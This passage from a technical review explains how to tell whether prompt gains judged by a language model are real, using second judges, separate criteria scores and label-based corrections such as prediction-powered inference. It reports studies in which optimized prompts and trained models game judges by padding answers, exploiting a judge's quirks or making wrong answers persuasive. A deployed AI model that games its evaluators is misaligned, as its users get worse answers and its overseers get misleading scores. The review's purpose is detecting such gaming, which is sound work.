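*Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by estimating the importance of every prompt segment from a single forward and backward pass through a model, then uses the estimates to decide what to edit. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a commercial model don't have. The estimates also don't distinguish segments that improve the answers from segments that raise the judge's scores for other reasons,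 so they can't replace the two columns of the table.

Removing instructions can also reveal unnecessary ones, such as the memorized answer key in Lumer and colleagues' research agent, which did not seem to help on new topics.

### Scoring with a different judge

The simplest check leaves the prompts and their outputs alone and changes the judge. To see what it can establish, split the gain that judge $j$ reports into three parts:

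$$\text{gain}_j = \Delta q + \Delta c + \Delta b_j.$$

$\Delta q$ is the gain in quality that both judges can recognize, $\Delta c$ is appeal to tastes that judges share, and $\Delta b_j$ is appeal to the quirks of judge $j$ alone. The optimizer kept prompts that scored well with judge 1, so $\Delta b_1$ is likely positive. It did not use judge 2's scores, so it could not select for $\Delta b_2$. Rescoring with judge 2 removes $\Delta b_1$ from the measured gain, but $\Delta c$ remains. Averaging over ten more judges would cancel more of the quirks but would not reduce $\Delta c$.

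A real gain can also disappear under judge 2 if that judge can't tell a correct legal argument from an incorrect one.

#### Law exams with a lenient and a strict judge

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this check in both directions on rewritten task prompts, using LEXam, a benchmark of open-ended questions from Swiss law exams in German and English. Qwen3-32B, the more lenient judge, and DeepSeek-V3, the stricter one, scored the answers.

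They optimized the task prompt for each of four models, once with each judge. In each of six rounds, the model analyzed answers that had scored below the baseline's and rewrote its own prompt to fix the problems it found. They used 60 questions for this feedback, 240 to select the best prompt and 2,541 others for the final test. Both judges then scored the results. The table shows gains over the original prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100.

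| Model | Lenient judge scores: optimized with lenient | Lenient judge scores: optimized with strict | Strict judge scores: optimized with lenient | Strict judge scores: optimized with strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +2.3 | +7.2 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.2 | +3.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +6.0 |

Every prompt kept a gain under the judge that played no part in selecting it, and all but the smallest of these gains are well outside the margin of error. This is good evidence that the gains don't just reflect one judge's quirks. Most of the gain measured when Qwen3-32B judged its own answers also remained when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, which lessens the concern about self-judging.

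Under the same judge, the prompts that Elganayni and colleagues optimized with the lenient judge score higher than those optimized with the strict judge in seven of eight comparisons, including three of four under the strict judge. They seem to score better whichever judge is used. Elganayni and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which prompts optimized with the lenient judge gained more when moved to the strict judge than prompts optimized with the strict judge gained when moved to the lenient one. Comparing prompts under the same judge is safer, because a point from one judge may not be equivalent to a point from the other.

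The prompts suggest a reason. The strict judge's feedback led to prohibitions and details from individual cases, such as a rule about the taxation of general partnerships, while the lenient judge's feedback led to general outlines for a legal analysis. Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimizing with lenient judges, but there is little evidence that leniency is the cause, because the two judges differ in more than strictness and each combination of model and judge had only one optimization run.

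They also optimized one model's prompt against the lowest score from a panel of judges, which raised the panel's score by only 0.8 points. Scored separately, the new prompt gained 1.0 point with the lenient judge and lost 0.8 with the strict one. They attribute this to the judges' criticisms pulling the prompt in opposite directions.

#### Tastes that judges share

The LEXam gains could still partly reflect greater appeal to the judges, because only language models scored the answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. In one case, the original prompt's wording had kept the model from reaching the correct answer. That points to some real improvement, but these ten questions were the ones most likely to show it. All ten new answers were also longer, and the judges didn't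 lower their scores for length, even when they commented on it.

One of the prompts shows how both judges could overlook a fault. LEXam's original prompt tells the model to answer in the language of the question, but the prompt that gpt-oss-20b wrote using the lenient judge's feedback says "Write in German" instead. Elganayni and colleagues report gains on both English and German questions. If the model followed this instruction, it answered English questions in German, and both judges still gave it higher scores.

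Wang and colleagues may have found a preference that different judges share. In their experiments with planted biases, which changed a model's weights, a model trained with a bonus for praising itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that such habits happen to suit the Arena-Hard judge, which wasn't used in the training. In Zhou's math experiment, judges from other companies accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, which also suggests that judges share preferences.

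A second judge is more informative when it scores several stages of the search. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also studies a trained model, which GPT-4o-mini rewarded for meeting medical criteria. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from another benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

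One score fell while the other rose, which suggests that the model had started to exploit GPT-4o-mini. A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between 31% and 72%, but not the opposite trends. Claude's errors could in principle also have changed as the answers changed. A team could check for the same problem in prompt optimization by having a second judge score every version the optimizer accepted, in order. If the team then deploys the version that the second judge scored highest, it needs another measure for the gain.

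### Scoring each quality separately

Asking a judge a different question can reveal more than switching to another judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a judge that checked its answers against a list of criteria. They then compared the model before and after training, using three judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

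With the criteria in front of them, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the inputs. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges' separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the reversal:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
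| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In the criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid. A model could therefore gain points by adding material and lose few if that material was wrong. This was with a good judge supplying the training reward, one that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. When a weaker judge was used in training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. Rescoring with better judges exposes the weaker judge's mistakes in applying the criteria, but it can't expose faults that the criteria leave out as long as every judge uses the same list.

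*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds a larger reversal in another trained model. The model's coverage score, based on a checklist for each medical question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness was scored on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The same language model gave both scores, so the difference comes from what it was asked to assess.

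The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Its answers were four times as long as before, but adjusting for length would not have fixed the underlying problem. When the researchers trained a version whose answers were 42% shorter, appropriateness was still only 27.1. It improved more when they kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. Giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them raised appropriateness to 34.9, and using a single overall verdict on the whole list raised it to 36.7.

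The harm came largely from adding up the points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Suppose the telephone company's rubric has ten criteria worth a point each. A reply with a greeting, an apology, payment options, a link and five other courtesies scores 9 even if the amount is wrong. A short reply with the right amount and due date might score 4. An optimizer given only the total will move toward replies like the first.

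The company should therefore report the gain on each criterion separately, and make the correct amount a condition for passing, so that courtesies can't offset a mistake. It should also keep a few criteria out of the optimization. Both studies changed a model's weights, so a rewritten prompt may do less damage. Still, a prompt can easily include an instruction to mention more things, which is much of what the trained models learned to do. Both studies also relied on language models for the final scores, so their separate ratings are better evidence that quality was traded away than of how much.

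### What each check can rule out

| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for length and style | The gain remains at equal length and formatting | The judge rewarded length or formatting | Other kinds of appeal, and extrapolation if the lengths don't overlap |
| Rewrite outputs into one style | The gain remains and the facts haven't changed | The judge rewarded wording, tone or layout | Content that is convincing but wrong |
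| Placebo prompt | The placebo earns little of the gain | Stylistic instructions alone produced the gain | Appeal that comes from the new task rules |
| Remove one instruction | The gain remains without it | The gain depends on that instruction | Overlapping instructions that hide each other's effects |
| Judge from another family | The gain remains | The prompt exploits one judge's quirks | Tastes that judges share, and gaps in a shared rubric |
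| Score criteria separately, with some held out | No criterion gets worse | The prompt traded one quality for another | Qualities that nobody listed, and errors the judge can't detect |

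## Estimating the true gain from many judge scores and few verified labels

Rewriting outputs, placebo prompts and second judges can help a team work out what affects its judge's scores, but measuring the real gain takes verified labels. Suppose the telephone company's judge can score both prompts on 2,000 new questions in an hour, but a clerk needs several minutes to look up each bill, so the company has time to verify only 200 questions. The labels alone give a trustworthy but rough estimate of the gain, while the judge scores give a precise estimate that may be wrong. Several methods combine the two, and they differ in what they assume about the judge's errors.

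### Why overall agreement is a poor guide

A judge's overall correlation with reference labels can overstate how well it distinguishes between answers to the same input, yet teams often cite this correlation to justify relying on a judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 inputs from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 for differences between answers to the same input.

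The overall figure is higher because some inputs get better answers than others no matter which system responds. Differences between inputs accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The telephone company's judge could likewise give high scores to every answer about a due date and low scores to every answer about a disputed charge. Those scores would correlate with accuracy even if the judge couldn't tell which of two answers to the same question was right.

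Landesberg then used the judge's scores to pick the best of the four answers to each input. These picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Ties were part of the problem, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 67% of pairs. When the judge instead compared two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the available improvement on 7,000 matched pairs, compared with 21% for separate scores. But 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. In a small test on 40 inputs, where GPT-5 compared all four answers with one another, it did worse with comparisons (69%) than with separate scores (80%).

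The reference labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg doesn't explain how they were made. They probably came from a language model too, because the answers seem to be from the same five systems as in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used GPT-5 for its reference scores. If so, the main result measures agreement between models. A test on 512 math problems with known answers showed a smaller drop, from 0.38 overall to 0.30 within a problem. The judge's picks in that test achieved 30% of the available improvement.

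As in the table-recognition study, picking the best output for one input is harder for a judge than comparing two prompts on average. Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be suitable for comparing averages. But an overall correlation is unlikely to reveal a bias toward one prompt. If the judge gave every answer from the new prompt a few extra points, this could create a false gain while barely changing the correlation.

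### Correcting with the judge's error rates

If the team knows how often its judge accepts correct and wrong answers, it can work backward from the pass rate to accuracy. Solving the earlier formula $p = A\,T + (1-A)\,F$ for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{p - F}{T - F}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. For the baseline prompt, the correction gives $(0.70-0.40)/(0.90-0.40) = 0.60$, the correct value.

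To save labels, the team might measure $T$ and $F$ once, on the baseline's answers, and reuse them for every new prompt. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Optimizing against the judge can break that condition. Prompt B is the invented rewrite that made wrong answers more persuasive without getting more bills right. Here is its accuracy calculated both ways:

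$$\text{with the baseline's rates: } \frac{0.83-0.40}{0.90-0.40} = 0.86 \qquad \text{with B's own rates: } \frac{0.83-0.65}{0.95-0.65} = 0.60.$$

Reusing the baseline's error rates increases the false gain from 13 points to 26. For prompt C, which has the same pass rate but didn't change the judge's error rates, 0.86 is correct. So each prompt's outputs need their own labels.

In general, reusing the rates divides the judge-scored gain by $T-F$. Since $T-F$ is normally between 0 and 1, this makes the gain larger without changing its sign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets for some.

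| Method | Mistral Large as judge (points) | Gemma 4 31B as judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference (described below) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges' raw scores favored Qwen, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake two to three times as large. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a $T-F$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38. Two prompts for the same model may well produce answers that are more alike than those of two different models, but prompt B shows that a rewrite can cause the same error.

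Using each system's own rates removes the bias but produced intervals too wide to be useful. The standard error given by Lee and colleagues explains why. With $N$ judged outputs, and $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong outputs among those labeled, it is

$$\frac{1}{T-F}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-A)^2F(1-F)}{n_0} + \frac{A^2\,T(1-T)}{n_1}}.$$

The correction divides any noise in the measured rates by $T-F$. For prompt B, with 2,000 judged answers and 200 labeled ones, the standard error is 8.6 points. Counting the correct answers among the 200 gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so here the correction is less precise than using the labels alone. A larger $T-F$ reduces the correction's error, which is a good reason to choose judges by $T-F$, also called Youden's $J$, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends.

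*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in its estimate, and lets them differ between groups of outputs. This would suit a judge that is reliable on due dates but lenient on disputed charges. The method still wouldn't justify reusing those rates after a prompt change that affects how persuasive the answers are.

### Correcting the difference directly

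The company wants to know the gain, and it can estimate that without working out $T$ and $F$. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, called *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. For each input $i$, let $j_i$ be the judge's score for the new prompt's output minus its score for the baseline's, and let $v_i$ be the same difference on the verified measure. The team has judge scores for all $N$ inputs and verified labels for a random $n$ of them. The estimated gain is

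$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} (v_i - j_i).$$

The first average is the judge-scored gain. The second estimates how far that gain is from the truth, using inputs where both are known.

Suppose the judge reports an average gain of 0.13 on the company's 2,000 questions. On the 200 labeled ones, the judge-scored gain is 0.12 but the verified gain is only 0.02. The judge overstates the gain by 0.10 there, so the estimate is

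$$0.13 + (0.02 - 0.12) = 0.03.$$

If the judge's differences and the corrections both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{2000} + \frac{0.5^2}{200}} = 0.037,$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. (This ignores the fact that the 200 questions are among the 2,000, which matters little here.) The company can rule out the 13-point gain that the judge reported, but it can't rule out a small loss.

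Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of verified labels. Having the judge score another 2,000 questions would shrink the margin of error only from 7.3 to 7.1 points, while verifying another 200 would shrink it to 5.4.

The method works for both prompts B and C because the labels cover outputs from the baseline and the new prompt. It requires a random sample of labels, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to the result. The estimate can also be far off in a single study. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler treats this as a warning about very poor judges, but an unlucky draw of labeled questions seems at least as likely to be the cause, because this version of the method gives an uninformative judge little weight and relies mostly on the labels.

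### How many labels a judge can save

In the telephone company's example, the judge's scores add almost no precision. If the verified differences also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 200 labels alone give an estimated gain of 0.02 with a margin of error of 0.07, about as precise as the combined estimate.

The company can do better by giving the judge a weight $w$:

$$\hat\Delta_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} v_i + w\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} j_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} j_i\right).$$

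Setting $w=1$ gives the earlier estimate, and setting $w=0$ leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++, a refinement that Fiedler used, sets $w$ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. In this example the best weight is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.025 with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.09. The weight also converts between scales, so the judge can score out of 10 while the clerk marks answers right or wrong.

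With the best weight, the judge makes $n$ labels as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels would be alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's differences and the verified ones. In the example $\rho$ is 0.5, so the 200 labels are worth about 258. Even with unlimited judge scores, doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71.

These are differences between two outputs for the same input, so the relevant correlation is the one within an input. If Landesberg's figure of 0.27 applied to the company's two prompts, using the judge would make each label worth at most 1.08 labels. The overall correlation of 0.47 would give 1.28. Landesberg also tested five judges on a sample of 500 inputs and found correlations within an input from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 would nearly double the value of the labels.

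A 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, cited in *Balanced Accuracy*, states a similar limit in its title, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as judge won't beat twice the data*. The limit can't hold for every judge, because by the formula above, a judge with a correlation well above 0.71 would more than double the value of the labels. The title restricts the claim to the frontier, where a team is unlikely to have a judge much stronger than the model it is testing. A team should probably plan on a judge saving it fewer than half of its labels unless a pilot shows otherwise.

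### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Landesberg and Narayan try to avoid starting again with each new prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. Label a sample of the baseline's outputs and fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected quality. The simplest version requires only that expected quality never falls as the judge's score rises. Another version also takes the length of the answer into account.
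2. Have the judge score the new prompt's outputs, and convert the scores with the curve.
3. Label 50 to 200 of the new prompt's outputs, and subtract the converted score from each label.
4. If these differences average close to zero, keep using the curve. If they don't, refit it with labels from the new prompt or decline to report a quality level.

They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena inputs, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the reference scores. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The curve also worked for a repeat run of the baseline, the same model with a modified system prompt, and a larger Llama model. But for a system told to give unhelpful answers, it overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

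The modified system prompt is the closest case to prompt optimization, but it wasn't optimized against the judge, so its success doesn't show that a curve will carry over to a prompt selected for high judge scores. In a separate experiment on programming problems, with unit tests as the verified measure, GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs and the test detected an overstatement of 0.065.

Too few labels can also let a bad calibration pass the test. A calibration fitted to the baseline's verdicts would put prompt B's accuracy at 67%, as Prentice's condition implies, when the truth is 60%. The test would detect this 7-point error only about 20% of the time with 50 labels and about 64% of the time with 200. Adding the average difference from step 3 to the estimate, whatever the test shows, would be safer. This amounts to prediction-powered inference with converted scores. Landesberg and Narayan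 mention this adjustment for calibrations that fail the test, but they prefer refitting the curve because the adjustment corrects only the average.

A curve fitted to the baseline can also understate a real improvement. It gives 67% for prompt C too, but the true figure is 86%. Landesberg and Narayan found a related weakness using 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. When the labeled sample had the same share of wins as the test data, their method's intervals were about nine times narrower than those from error-rate correction. When the labeled sample had 30% wins instead of about 51%, their estimate was off by 14 points, while error-rate correction stayed within 1 point. Optimization is supposed to change the share of correct answers, so this weakness matters even when the judge is no more likely than before to accept a wrong answer.

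### Which inputs to label

The simplest safe choice is to draw inputs at random and label both prompts' outputs for each one. Labeling the inputs where the judge is least certain, such as those where its top scores are nearly tied, can make the estimate less precise. Landesberg found this when estimating how much the judge's picks improved on random choice. Compared with random labeling, labeling close calls increased the estimate's variance by 20% when a quarter of the inputs were labeled and doubled it when half were. The spread of the judge's scores explained only 2.5% of the variation in the size of the errors, so it was a poor way to predict where labels were needed.

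The company may still want extra labels for disputed charges, where mistakes are costly. It then has to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it labels 20% of disputes and 5% of other questions, each labeled dispute stands for 5 disputes and each other labeled question stands for 20. Without these weights, disputes would count four times as much as they should relative to other questions.

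Fewer labels are also needed when the two prompts often give the same answer, because only questions with different answers need checking. Suppose both replies state the same amount and due date on 60% of questions and a program can recognize this. Then 200 checks cover a random sample of about 500 questions, which saves more labels than using most judges would. This works for checking facts against records, but not for rating tone or clarity, which can differ between replies with the same facts.

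### Why labels wear out

Labels are independent evidence about a prompt only if they weren't used to write or choose it. If the company uses the same 200 answers from its billing records to correct the judge's score for every candidate, and keeps the candidate with the highest corrected gain, it is optimizing against those labels. With 16 equally good candidates, a standard error of 3.5 points on each gain and independent errors, the winner would appear to gain about 6 points when the true gain is zero. The real inflation would be somewhat smaller because the candidates share a baseline, but correcting for the judge's bias doesn't remove it.

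This mistake is easy to make with answer keys, because a key can score any new output for the same question. Human ratings apply only to the outputs that were rated, so a new prompt needs new ratings. Even with new ratings, feeding raters' comments to the rewriter makes the inputs behind those comments unsuitable for the final estimate, because the next prompt may contain fixes for those cases.

Testing a calibration curve on the labels used to fit it is a subtler version of the same mistake. With the kind of curve that Landesberg and Narayan use, the average prediction exactly equals the average of the labels it was fitted to. The average difference between the two is therefore always zero, and the test always passes. They avoid this in their estimates by calculating each difference with a curve fitted to other inputs. They also recommend refreshing the labeled set periodically, and choosing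 the main comparisons in advance when testing many systems.

The search should therefore not use the labels for the final comparison, and each new round of optimization needs fresh ones. Fresh questions also keep the labels current as bills change and the company updates its judge.

### Reporting the estimate

A margin of error calculated from judge scores alone covers the variation between inputs but not the judge's bias. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the reference value in none of 50 runs. After the scores were corrected with labels and the intervals included the correction's uncertainty, about 95% of them did. These intervals were for each system's average quality. An interval for the gain can be more reliable, because any bias that the two prompts share cancels out.

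Lee and colleagues therefore recommend intervals that reflect uncertainty from both the judged outputs and the labeled ones. Fiedler adds that a report should state whether the estimate is raw or corrected, how many labels it used, and whether the compared systems shared those labels. It should also give $T$, $F$ and $T-F$ for each system, and the difference in $T-F$ between them, all with intervals.

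Shared error rates can give a wrong result even when the difference in $T-F$ looks like zero. On math questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well either judge assessed the two models, whose true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Correcting with shared rates still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. An error of that size could easily decide which prompt the company deploys when the real gain is only a point or two.
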